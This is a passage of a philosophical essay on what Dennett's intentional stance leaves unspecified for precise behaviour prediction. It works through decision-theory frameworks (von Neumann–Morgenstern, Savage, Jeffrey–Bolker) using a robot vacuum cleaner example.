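# What Must Be Specified Before Attributing Rationality Predicts Behaviour

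## How the intentional stance predicts behaviour, and what it leaves open

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do. An observer attributes beliefs and desires to the system, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and works out which action to expect. People do this with one another all day, mostly without noticing, and also with dogs, chess programs and household robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named and described the practice in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Researchers have since taken the idea from the philosophy of mind into experiments on how people understand robots.

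The intentional stance has two parts. The observer attributes mental states to a system, such as a robot's belief that its battery is low, and assumes that the system will do what is rational given its beliefs and desires. This rationality assumption lets the observer predict behaviour from mental states, but it identifies a particular action only when someone has specified what the system could do, what each option would lead to, how much the system wants each result, and what rule it uses to choose. Dennett specified little of this. Whether that matters depends on how exact a prediction the observer wants.

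### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett starts with a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One method, the physical stance, is to treat the machine as a physical object, find out the state of its parts, and use the laws of nature to calculate its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice because the machine has far too many relevant variables. People reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with one obvious cause, such as a computer that doesn't answer because it isn't plugged in. It is also the only stance from which an observer can predict a malfunction.

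The design stance predicts what the machine will do from what its parts are for, regardless of what they are made of. A player who knows the program can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand, and the prediction will be correct so long as nothing breaks. The observer can consider large parts, such as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or small ones, such as transistors and switches. A typist takes the same stance in expecting the bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin.

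By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their own programmers to predict from the design or physical stance. A player can still use the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expecting the computer to make it. Like the design stance, this assumes that the machine is in working order, but it also assumes that the design is good enough to find the best move. The observer needs to know much less about how the machine works inside, but the prediction will now fail if the program is badly designed, even when it is in perfect working order.

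None of this requires the computer to really have beliefs. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour an observer can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He remarked that the calculation is the same whether the observer calls what is ascribed beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies Dennett's three stances to a housekeeping robot. An observer taking the physical stance reasons about the robot's gears, one taking the design stance reasons about its processor, memory or user interface, and one taking the intentional stance reasons about what it believes and wants.

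### The recipe

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the method in steps. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Much depends on how "ought" is interpreted here, and Dennett offers some rules of thumb. The observer credits the system with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. (A person in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but normally doesn't because it is of no interest.) The observer then attributes basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them.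 False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. The observer initially assumes that the system is ideally rational, believing everything its beliefs imply and never contradicting itself, and then revises that assumption downward as the evidence requires.

*Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese, without having read any maze experiments. This case is easy because the desire to eat and the desire to avoid the cat both favour the same hole. If the cheese were next to the cat, a prediction would require knowing how hungry the mouse is and how likely it thinks the cat is to catch it. Dennett's last step calls for "a little practical reasoning", which he says will yield a decision in many instances though not in all, but he does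 not explain how the reasoning goes. A footnote in *Intentional Systems* refers the reader to a paper by the philosopher John Vickers on the relative strength of beliefs and desires.

Dennett was more open about the limits of the intentional stance in 1971 than his later summary suggests. He wrote that a prediction from this stance is relative to the system's goals, its constraints and the information it has, including misinformation. In chess, the goals form a weighted hierarchy of checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The observer asks what it would be most rational for the system to do given all of these. A player's forecast may depend on whether the computer knows where the pieces stand, and also on whether it knows that this particular opponent cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for trading knights against bishops.

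Such a forecast can fail even if the computer works perfectly. The observer may be unable to find out what goals and information the computer has, or may be too weak a player to find the best move from them. A better-informed or stronger player would overcome these problems. Dennett also allows for cases where the goals and information "do not dictate any one best move", which greater skill cannot resolve. Either the moves are equally good, or the description of the goals is not detailed enough to distinguish them, and the observer cannot always know which. Dennett adds that there may be no clear criteria for what counts as optimal. He called these predictions "very precarious" and credited the programmers with making them come true often enough to be useful.

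Chess also makes the method look better than it is, because the rules specify every legal move and the position it produces. The player therefore knows what the computer could do and what would immediately follow, and the only hard part is judging which position is better. A machine moving about a flat has no rules that list its possible actions and their results.

### A vacuum cleaner with a low battery

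In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, the philosopher Edoardo Datteri (2026) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen after its battery light comes on. An observer explains the turn by attributing to the robot a desire to recharge and two beliefs, that its battery is running out and that the docking station is in the kitchen. Given that desire and those beliefs, turning towards the kitchen was rational, and the observer expects the robot to carry on to the dock. An observer who remembers leaving a bin in front of the dock will therefore know to move it.

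Datteri points out that explaining the turn is easier than predicting the next move, because the observer already knows the behaviour and can look for beliefs and desires that would make it rational. When predicting, the observer can't use the unknown behaviour to select beliefs and desires, and so has to get them from elsewhere and then derive an action from them.

Datteri argues that the rationality assumption, as Dennett left it, does not allow that last derivation to be made with any precision. To make a precise prediction, the observer would need to define the set of possible actions and have criteria for calculating their consequences and for assigning expected utilities to those consequences in relation to the system's goals. These terms come from classical decision theory, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted average desirability of their outcomes. In Datteri's view, adopting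 the whole theory would not solve the problem, because a classical decision process can be implemented in many ways, and each implementation needs these details before it can produce a prediction.

The two beliefs and the one desire are not enough to predict whether the robot vacuum cleaner will drive to the dock at once or first finish the strip of carpet it is on. The observer also needs to know whether finishing the strip is among the robot's options. If it is, the observer needs to know whether the robot would still have enough charge to reach the kitchen afterwards, which the belief that the battery is running out does not settle. If the robot also wants a clean floor, the observer needs to know how much it wants that compared with a full battery. Finishing the strip may also carry a small risk of getting stranded in the hall. A cautious robot might then act differently from one that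 goes by the average outcome, even if their beliefs and desires are identical, so the observer also needs a choice rule, which selects a single action based on all of this.

Two observers could therefore attribute the same beliefs and desires to the robot and still expect different behaviour from it. Datteri concludes in a note that, because people may differ on how to calculate the most rational action, we learn little about what someone expects a robot to do from knowing that they take the intentional stance towards it.

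### Dennett and decision theory

Dennett did connect his theory to classical decision theory, at least in name, so Datteri's claim that he never does needs correcting. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, quotes a passage from Dennett's "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" that envisages a general theory of intentional systems as a "close kin of" epistemic logic, decision theory and game theory, and as overlapping with them. Datteri also cites Dennett's essay, for its rules about which beliefs and desires to attribute. Ten years earlier, Dennett had already described game theory as "inescapably Intentional" and had argued that economics predicts as well as it does because people come close to being optimal operators in the marketplace.

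There is little sign that Dennett worked out the kinship. Stich reports three principles from the essay, which Dennett himself presents as rough and ready. A system has the beliefs it should have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it so far. It has the desires that suit its biological needs and the workable ways of meeting them. It will do what would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires. The third principle restates the rationality assumption. Like the 1971 paper and *True Believers*, it contains no probabilities or utilities and no procedure for combining them.

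Stich did not think the neighbouring disciplines could fill this gap. He wrote that, even together, they do not tell anyone what a given system ought to believe or desire, or how it should act on the beliefs and desires it has. He took Dennett to agree that the theory was in its infancy, and was content to let common-sense intuition stand in for it. Dennett seems to have been in no hurry to develop it. Datteri quotes a line from Dennett's 1980s work: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say". Dennett also claims there that he has good reasons for resisting the demand, and says only that rationality is not deductive closure or logical consistency. Datteri's sentence is therefore wrong as history, since Dennett did assert a kinship with these disciplines, but the complaint behind it stands, since he left others to work out the connection.

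*Game Theory Game Situations and Rational Expectations* applies Dennett's view to three assumptions behind Aumann and Dreze's game-theoretic account of rational expectations. It finds a plausible defence of one assumption, a new but "not entirely convincing" interpretation of the second, and no satisfactory rationale for the third.

### Coarse and precise predictions

A defender of Dennett can answer that the stance plainly works without all these specifications. Dennett predicted that if he asked 1,000 mathematicians in the United States to multiply seven by five, over 900 of them would answer thirty-five. He allowed for a few who would mishear, misspeak or be difficult, and was ready to bet money on the rest. He made this prediction without listing possible actions or assigning utilities. He also thought it would hold for any Martians people could converse with, since it depends on nothing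 peculiar to human psychology.

*True Believers* adds cases in which the stance narrows the range of likely actions without identifying the exact one. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so a player who cannot predict the computer's exact move can still rule out most of the others. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or what a politician will say, but one may be confident that the trader will not buy utilities today, and it may be obvious that the politician will side with the unions against the party.

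Dennett's best example of prediction from the intentional stance is a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, checks that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to get a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to work out the car's path through every intersection. Dennett considers it a strength that the intentional stance leaves out such detail. For example, a broker can order five hundred shares of General Motors with many different finger movements, and the effect on the market will be the same.

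The successes are real, and Datteri's charge does not apply to them, because it concerns precise predictions. Coarse predictions do well where the missing details make no difference, or where the situation has already supplied them. For the mathematicians, almost any way of filling in the details gives the same result, because saying "thirty-five" takes no effort and is correct, whatever else a mathematician wants that day. The mouse with the cat on one side and the cheese on the other is a similar case.

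In a second version of the mathematician experiment, which Dennett devised to tease the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, the situation supplies the possible actions. The mathematician is strapped into a box so that only the head can move, and is shown a card with the question on it. Two buttons, marked "35" and "34", are within reach. After a few electric shocks, the mathematician is told "Answer now!" Dennett predicts that a statistically significant number of mathematicians will press "35" with their foreheads. He is predicting a bodily movement, far more exactly than anyone could for the thousand mathematicians at liberty. According to Dennett, he can do so because the box leaves only one movement that would count as giving the right answer. The precision therefore came from whoever built the box and so fixed the set of actions.

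The vacuum cleaner's options are not limited in this way. "It will end up at the dock" is a coarse prediction and probably a true one, whether the robot leaves now or after finishing the carpet. A precise prediction would name one action from a stated list, such as that the robot will stop cleaning now and head for the kitchen. This would tell an owner whose bin is in the way how soon to move it. The precision matters more to anyone testing the attribution. The coarse prediction holds if the robot leaves at once, if it delays, and if it wanders for an hour and bumps into the dock by luck, but the precise one fails in the last two cases. The precise prediction can also distinguish between observers who agree on the coarse one, such as one who thinks the robot wants only to recharge and another who thinks it also wants a clean floor.

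Adam Morton (1996), in *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, questions a more basic assumption, that everyday psychology is mainly for predicting what people will do. He grants that people have significant knowledge of what others can and will do, which he calls the prediction fact. But he doubts the prediction thesis, which holds that the information about others that people use in their own decisions consists largely of predictions of specific actions. He quotes Dennett's claim that people use the intentional strategy "all the time" as an example of taking the thesis for granted.

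Morton gives three everyday examples of people who think about another mind without first forecasting an action and then deciding. Arthur wants to please Zenaida, who spends hours tying bassoon reeds, so he has a carpenter make her a special stand. He has no idea where she will put it or how often she will use it, and he needs only to be right that she will like it. Wilma goes to a restaurant to meet the unreliable Dashiel because she can think of no likelier place, although she thinks the chance that he will be there is less than half. Xantippe posts a rare stamp to a buyer without knowing whether he will pay in full, and starts checking his reputation in case he doesn't. Morton distinguishes predictions, which go into a decision, from expectations, which come out of one. He also gives a structural reason for doing without predictions. When two people's choices depend on each other, one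 person's forecast of what the other will do may change once she realises that the other can foresee it, and sometimes the forecast never settles.

Morton says he is not arguing directly that the thesis is false, only that the needs of social life do not support it. His structural point is also weaker for the vacuum cleaner, which does not revise its plans in light of what its owner expects. His objection does not affect what a precise prediction requires, but it may help explain why the vagueness of "rational" has caused so little trouble in daily life. If people seldom need to know exactly which action another person will take, they have little reason to notice that the recipe often fails to specify one.

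### What the InStance questionnaire measures

Researchers in human–robot interaction want to know what people expect of robots. Their most developed instrument is the InStance questionnaire, which Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. It presents 34 scenarios with a humanoid robot called iCub, each shown in three photographs. For each scenario, the participant moves a slider between a description that uses mental terms and one that doesn't, and the average slider position gives a score from 0 to 100. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards, its human opponent looks away, and the robot leans over. The slider runs between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

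Datteri objects that this measures only half of the intentional stance. A participant who chooses the first description credits iCub with a desire to see the cards. The choice does not reveal whether the participant thinks iCub acts on its desires rationally or irrationally, or runs on fixed regularities that link its mental states to its movements. These views can lead to quite different expectations about what iCub will do when the opponent looks away again, but the slider records the same score for all of them.

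Datteri points to a 1995 study of infants by Gergely and colleagues as a model for a better test. One group of twelve-month-olds watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle. A second group watched the ball take the same path when the obstacle stood behind it and did not block its way. Then the experimenters removed the obstacle. The first group was more surprised when the ball repeated its curve than when it went straight, even though they had only seen it curve before. In this experiment, "rational" meant only taking the shortest path that avoids the obstacles. With this definition, the experimenters could work out which path a rational ball would take before they tested any infants.

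## The decision problem in classical decision theory

The infant experiment could use a simple definition of "rational" because only the length of the path mattered and nothing was uncertain. Classical decision theory defines rational choice for systems that want several things to different degrees and don't know exactly what their actions will lead to. Its founders mostly wanted to work out how people should choose. Buchak's *Decision Theory* distinguishes this normative use from an interpretive one, in which an observer infers what people believe and want from what they prefer. An observer using the intentional stance does the reverse, predicting an action from the beliefs and desires they attribute.

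### The parts of a decision problem

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, introduces the parts of a decision problem with the example of an omelette. A cook has five good eggs broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The three actions and two possible conditions of the egg give six results, ranging from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs. Savage lists them in a table with a row for each action and a column for each condition.

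Classical decision theory usually represents a decision problem as a table. The rows are the action set, the alternatives from which the system chooses. Richard Bradley's chapter *Decision Problems* counts something as an option only if the agent can do it and can refrain from doing it. The columns are the states, the ways the world might be that affect what an action leads to. The observer has to list them so that exactly one is true, whatever the system does. Each cell holds an outcome, the result of that action in that state, described in as much detail as the system cares about. The observer then adds a credence for each state, the probability the system itself gives it, and a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the system wants it.

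These five ingredients (actions, states, outcomes, credences and utilities) make up the decision problem. They do not yet single out an action. That takes a choice rule, and the classical rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(o(a, s))

Here *a* is an action from the action set and *s* is one of the states. *o(a, s)* is the outcome of doing *a* when *s* is the true state, and *u(o(a, s))* is the utility of that outcome. *P(s)* is the system's credence in *s*, and its credences in all the states add up to one. Σₛ means adding up the products of *P(s)* and *u(o(a, s))* for every state. *EU(a)* is therefore the average utility of the action, weighted by the system's credence in each state.

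The idea of averaging is much older than the theory. As Buchak recounts, Blaise Pascal proposed in his letters to Pierre Fermat that players who break off a game of chance should divide the stakes according to the average of what each stood to win. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, because an extra coin benefits a rich person less than a poor one, but he gave everybody the same utility function. In the modern theory, each chooser has its own utilities and credences. An observer of robots needs this flexibility, because a vacuum cleaner's utilities can hardly be the same as its owner's.

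### The vacuum cleaner at the hall door

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner with the low battery is heading for its dock. It can take the direct route through the hall door or go the long way round. It has a credence of 0.8 that the door is open. On the direct route, it docks quickly if the door is open, but runs out of charge and is stranded if the door is blocked. The long way leads to the dock in either case, but slowly. An observer who assigns a utility of 10 to quick docking, 7 to slow docking and 0 to being stranded can fill in the whole table.

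| Action | Door open (credence 0.8) | Door blocked (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Quick docking: 10 | Stranded: 0 | 8 |
| Long way round | Slow docking: 7 | Slow docking: 7 | 7 |

The direct route scores (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. The long way scores (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 7) = 7. The observer predicts that the robot will take the direct route.

If *p* is the robot's credence that the door is open, the direct route is worth 10*p* and the long way is worth 7 whatever *p* is. The rule therefore predicts the direct route if *p* is above 0.7 and the long way if it is below. At exactly 0.7 the two routes tie, like Dennett's equally good chess moves, and the rule doesn't predict which one the robot will take. To predict the direct route, the observer only needs to know that the credence is above 0.7, not that it is exactly 0.8.

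The credence is the robot's, not the observer's. An owner who has just shut the hall door knows that the direct route will fail. If the robot can't detect this, its credence is still 0.8, and the owner should predict, correctly, that it will head for the door and get stuck.

This is the kind of precise prediction that Datteri found missing from Dennett's recipe, but the observer supplied every entry in the table, including utilities such as 7, which nobody can determine just by looking at a robot or a person.

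### Lotteries with known probabilities

Decision theorists answered this difficulty by starting from preferences. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. If a system's preferences obey the axioms, someone who knows enough of those preferences can work out the numbers that describe them. The three main versions of the theorem differ in what the theorist has to assume at the start.

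John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) worked with lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorist takes these probabilities as given. The direct route becomes a lottery with a 0.8 chance of quick docking and a 0.2 chance of being stranded, while the long way leads to slow docking for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. Under Continuity, if one outcome is worse than a second and the second worse than a third, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Independence is the most disputed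 axiom, since many people violate it without seeming irrational.

If the preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function that represents them, and it is unique up to positive linear transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the preferences they represent. Doubling the robot's utilities and adding 5 turns 10, 7 and 0 into 25, 19 and 5. The expected utilities become 21 and 19, and the prediction still flips at a credence of 0.7. The choice of 10 and 0 was a convention, like the numbers a thermometer assigns to the boiling and freezing points. On any such scale, the robot's utility for slow docking is seven tenths of the way from its utility for being stranded to its utility for docking quickly, which is why the prediction flips at 0.7.

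In this format the credence of 0.8 is an input, so nobody can use the theorem to find it. That works for roulette, where the odds are known. The encyclopedia contrasts roulette with a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. Even with good weather statistics for the region, the mountaineer must judge how well they were collected and whether they apply today. The robot in the hall is in the mountaineer's position because it isn't given the odds either.

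### Savage's acts

Savage derived probabilities instead of taking them as given. He started with a set of states, a set of outcomes and the agent's preferences between acts, and he defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The act "direct route", for example, assigns quick docking to the state where the door is open and being stranded to the state where it is blocked. If the preferences satisfy his six axioms, they yield a unique probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes that is as unique as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

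Preferences can reveal a belief. Suppose a tester offers the robot a choice between a full charge if the door is open and a full charge if it is blocked. The prize is the same, so the robot can prefer the first offer only if it thinks the door is more likely to be open. To measure the robot's credence, the tester could replace the second offer with a full charge if a ball drawn from five is one of four named in advance. If the robot considers each ball equally likely to be drawn and is indifferent between the two offers, its credence that the door is open is 0.8.

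The method requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including those that none of its options would bring about. Two states and three outcomes give nine such assignments, or acts, but the robot has only two routes. One of the other seven acts is "quick docking if the door is blocked, stranded if it is open", which no route through the flat will produce. The agent actually has to rank far more than nine acts, because one of the axioms requires events of arbitrarily small probability. The theorist therefore has to split the two states further, for example by the results of repeated coin tosses.

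The theory also has a deeper problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an internal tension. One of Savage's axioms requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state where it occurs. That is plausible only if the description of the outcome includes everything that affects its value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But then one of the acts the agent must rank delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Similarly, if the robot's quick docking were described as "docking by way of the open hall door", some act would have to produce that outcome when the door is blocked. Describing outcomes more carefully therefore creates more of these nonsensical acts.

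According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two constant acts (acts with the same outcome in every state).

Another of Savage's axioms, the Sure Thing Principle, lets the agent ignore any state in which two acts lead to the same outcome. This is reasonable only if the choice of act doesn't affect how likely the states are. The encyclopedia's example is a smoker deciding whether to quit. The natural states, "lives long" and "dies early", are unsuitable because smoking changes their probabilities, so the theorist has to use something like the smoker's physical susceptibility to tobacco. To know that the states meet this condition, the theorist must already know which things the agent believes to be independent of its own acts, so the method for discovering beliefs relies on some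 knowledge of them.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Richard Jeffrey (1965) gave up the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory the agent has credences and desires about propositions, such as "it will rain" or "the robot takes the direct route", and an action is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it might be true:

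Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The propositions *pᵢ* divide *p* into separate cases, and *P(pᵢ | p)* is the credence in each case, supposing *p* is true. If *p* is "the robot takes the direct route", the cases are that it does so with the door open and that it does so with the door blocked. If the robot's credence that the door is open, supposing it takes that route, is 0.8, the answer is 8, as before. Because the credence is conditional on the action, the smoker can now think about length of life directly. The agent also never has to rank anything it considers impossible.

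In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) prefer this format to Savage's for that reason, and also because it allows an agent that is part of the world it reasons about to have beliefs about its own choices. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, however, each argued that an agent cannot assign probabilities to acts under its own control, as Buchak notes. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein also distinguish a framework for describing beliefs and desires from the rule that selects an action, and point out that Jeffrey's framework can be combined with more than one rule.

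Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. The theorist takes as given a rich set of propositions, each of which can be divided further, and the agent's preferences between them. Jeffrey admitted that one of the axioms, Impartiality, has little intuitive appeal: "The axiom is there because we need it". The theorem again yields credences and desirabilities, but the preferences determine them much less precisely than in Savage's theory. Unless the desirabilities are unbounded, the same preferences fit several probability functions, which can disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

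The robot example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the robot gives equal credence to taking either route. The table below gives two descriptions of its attitudes. The second comes from the first by multiplying the credence of each case by (0.1 × desirability + 0.25) and dividing its desirability by the same amount.

| Case | Credence, first description | Desirability, first description | Credence, second description | Desirability, second description |
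|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, door open | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Direct route, door blocked | 0.10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Long way, door open | 0.40 | 7 | 0.38 | 7.37 |
| Long way, door blocked | 0.10 | 7 | 0.095 | 7.37 |

Both descriptions rank every proposition built from these four cases in the same order, and in both the robot prefers the direct route. But conditional on taking that route, the robot is 80% confident that the door is open in the first description and about 95% confident in the second. Someone who knew all the robot's preferences between these propositions could not tell which description was right.

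How bad this is depends on what the theorist wanted. Economists who accept only preferences as evidence have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be one of the main reasons. James Joyce thinks the result is right because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs. He would restore uniqueness by adding conditions on the agent's judgements of which propositions are more likely. Bradley restores it by letting the agent have preferences about conditional propositions too.

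### Mental states or a summary of choices

All three theorems begin with preferences, and there are two accounts of what a preference is. Under the mentalist reading, preferences, credences and utilities are mental states that cause choices. On this reading, the robot takes the direct route because it is confident about the door and wants to dock quickly. Under the behavioural reading, preferring the direct route just is taking it, or being disposed to take it, when both routes are available. Utilities and credences are then a compact record of a pattern of choices. Savage leaned towards the behavioural reading, at least about evidence. He thought it very important that decisions between acts, not answers to introspective questions, should settle what someone prefers.

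How we interpret preferences affects the axioms. If preferences are choices, Completeness is almost guaranteed, since an agent faced with two options will end up doing one or the other. If they are judgements, the agent may have no view about some pairs of options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

It also affects what an observer can predict. Read as a summary of choices, the theory can be used to forecast further choices, provided the system keeps choosing consistently. An observer who has learned the robot's credence from some bets on the door, and its utilities from other choices, can predict what it will do with a combination of stakes it has never faced. The observer needs no view about what happens inside the machine. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading partly on this ground, noting that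 researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours.

The mentalist reading lets an observer predict what happens when a belief or a desire changes. If the credence is a real state of the robot with causes of its own, an observer who knows that the robot's camera has just detected a closed door can infer that the credence has fallen and predict that the robot will take the long way round, even if it has never gone that way before. The observer couldn't tell from a record of past choices alone how the robot would respond to a closed door. These extra predictions are only as reliable as the assumption that something in the robot responds to evidence and guides its movements as a credence should. Behavioural theorists also need some assumptions about the agent's mental states. Thoma concedes that they must describe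 the options in a way that fits what the agent believes or perceives about them, or its choices will look inconsistent whenever its information changes.

Thoma argues that the mentalist reading does not explain choices in the way that everyday psychology does, although most philosophers favour it because it seems to. Her argument matters to anyone who hopes to derive utilities directly from ordinary desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision-theoretic model whose only outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea" can represent both choices only if she is indifferent, and the flatmate knows she isn't, because she would have put up with some inconvenience to get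 the drink she chose. The model therefore has to use outcomes such as drinking this particular tea, with this much caffeine, on the day of a meeting. The flatmate's explanation relies on desires for simple things like the taste of coffee, whereas the model relies on preferences between whole situations, and Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental state for each such preference.

Her conclusion about mental states is controversial. Functionalists hold that a preference counts as a mental state if it plays the part of a desire in explaining what the agent does, however the agent works inside. But the two kinds of description differ whether or not functionalists are right. "The robot wants to recharge" ascribes the same kind of desire as in the flatmate example. The table assigns utilities to docking quickly, docking slowly and being stranded, and the desire to recharge doesn't determine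 how far apart those utilities are.

### Other representations of the same choices

Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that Savage's theorem gives an observer one definite set of credences only if the observer assumes the expected utility formula from the start. Preferences that fit this formula also fit others in which the degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

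Edward Elliott's undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through a version of Zynda's example that multiplies every probability by 9 and adds 1. The robot's degrees of belief in the open and the blocked door become 8.2 and 2.8. The rule for valuing an action changes to match. For each state, it now multiplies the degree of belief by the utility and subtracts the utility, then adds up the results. The direct route scores (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 72, and the long way scores (8.2 × 7 − 7) + (2.8 × 7 − 7) = 63. These are nine times the old values, so the robot's choice and all its other preferences stay the same.

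Under the behavioural reading, the difference between the two sets of numbers doesn't matter, because both summarise the same choices. A mentalist has to decide whether they describe different minds, and Elliott thinks that in this case they don't. He compares changing the scale of belief and adjusting the rule to fit with converting metres into inches and rewriting a law of physics to match. He says the same about multiplying all the credences by ten, and about a version that replaces addition with multiplication.

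He also describes two alternatives that he thinks do describe different psychologies. One gives the agent distorted credences and an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the distortion. The other lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Under the second, the robot's credence that the door is open could be 0.5. Quick docking would then have a utility of 16, slow docking would have a utility of 11.2 if the door is open and 2.8 if it is blocked, and being stranded would stay at 0. The expected utilities are still 8 and 7. One observer could therefore describe a robot that is fairly sure the door is open, and another a robot that has no idea whether it is open but cares more about docking when it is.

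The second robot sounds contrived, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that inference to the best explanation favours the ordinary expected utility account as the account of what the agent believes and wants. That seems right for a vacuum cleaner, but it requires evidence from outside the theorem. If the robot has found the door open on eight of its last ten trips, the observer has a reason to attribute to it a credence near 0.8 that the door is open, following Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs.

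### What a theorem needs before it starts

An observer could use the theorems to calculate the robot's credences and utilities from its preferences and then predict its choices, but this method is incomplete. Frank Ramsey proposed something like it in 1926, when he suggested measuring how strongly people believe things by what they would choose in hypothetical gambles. Buchak traces a line from Ramsey to Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who treated maximising expected utility as a principle for interpreting other people. Taken strictly, the principle would make anyone who broke the axioms unintelligible, and people do break them. Buchak therefore proposes interpreting a person's preferences as a whole. For example, somebody who usually gets up at seven to go running, but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, still prefers to exercise in the morning. An observer who assigns credences and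 utilities this way must accept that some predictions will fail.

The method has a more basic limit when an observer wants a prediction. The observer doesn't yet know whether the robot prefers the direct route or the long way, so they have to infer its credences and utilities from its other choices. Those choices help only if they concern the same outcomes and states, described in the same way, so someone must already have drawn up the table.

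The theorems give the observer no method for doing that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a set of outcomes, Savage with states and outcomes, and Bolker with a set of propositions, and in each case the preferences are between options that the theorist has already described. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, discusses decision theorists who regard the classical theory as pure mathematics. He replies that, on their view, the theory can't recommend anything until a second theory settles what its "actions" are. He also leaves open where the sets of alternatives and outcomes come from. *Decision Problems* notes that people can frame the same situation in many ways, and that if they can't identify the options, the relevant conditions or the consequences, the theory is inapplicable rather than false.

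Bradley suggests that a good frame should include the features that affect the choice, such as the chance of rain for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, and leave out those that don't, such as dust storms on Mars. It should also use features that the decision maker can judge. This advice is for the person making the decision, and it depends on what that person cares about and can keep track of. An observer who wants to predict a robot needs the frame that fits the robot, which may be quite different from the one the observer would find useful in its place.

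Savage expected the objection that his decision tables were incomplete, and his answer was to enlarge them. If the cook in his example doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two. If a ruined omelette would call for another decision, "break into bowl" becomes several acts, one of which is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast in case of disaster. Taken to the limit, this would require a person to choose a single plan for every detail of their life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". In practice, people isolate a smaller decision problem, a "small world", and solve that. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing small worlds and suspected that no complete and sharply defined principles existed, though he thought people mostly agreed in practice.

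He was thinking of people who have made such choices all their lives. Two owners watching the same vacuum cleaner have less information. If one lists two routes and the other adds a third option, waiting by the door until somebody opens it, both can apply the formula correctly and still predict different actions.

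## Fixing the set of possible actions

Two owners can agree on everything their robot vacuum cleaner believes and wants and still list different actions for it. Suppose one of them knows that the robot can check the hall door first. It drives to a spot where its camera can see the door, then takes the direct route if the door is open and the long way round if it is blocked. Checking uses time and charge either way, so this owner assigns it a utility of 9.5 if the door is open and 6.5 if it is blocked, half a point less than quick docking and slow docking respectively.

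| Action | Door open (credence 0.8) | Door blocked (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 | 8 |
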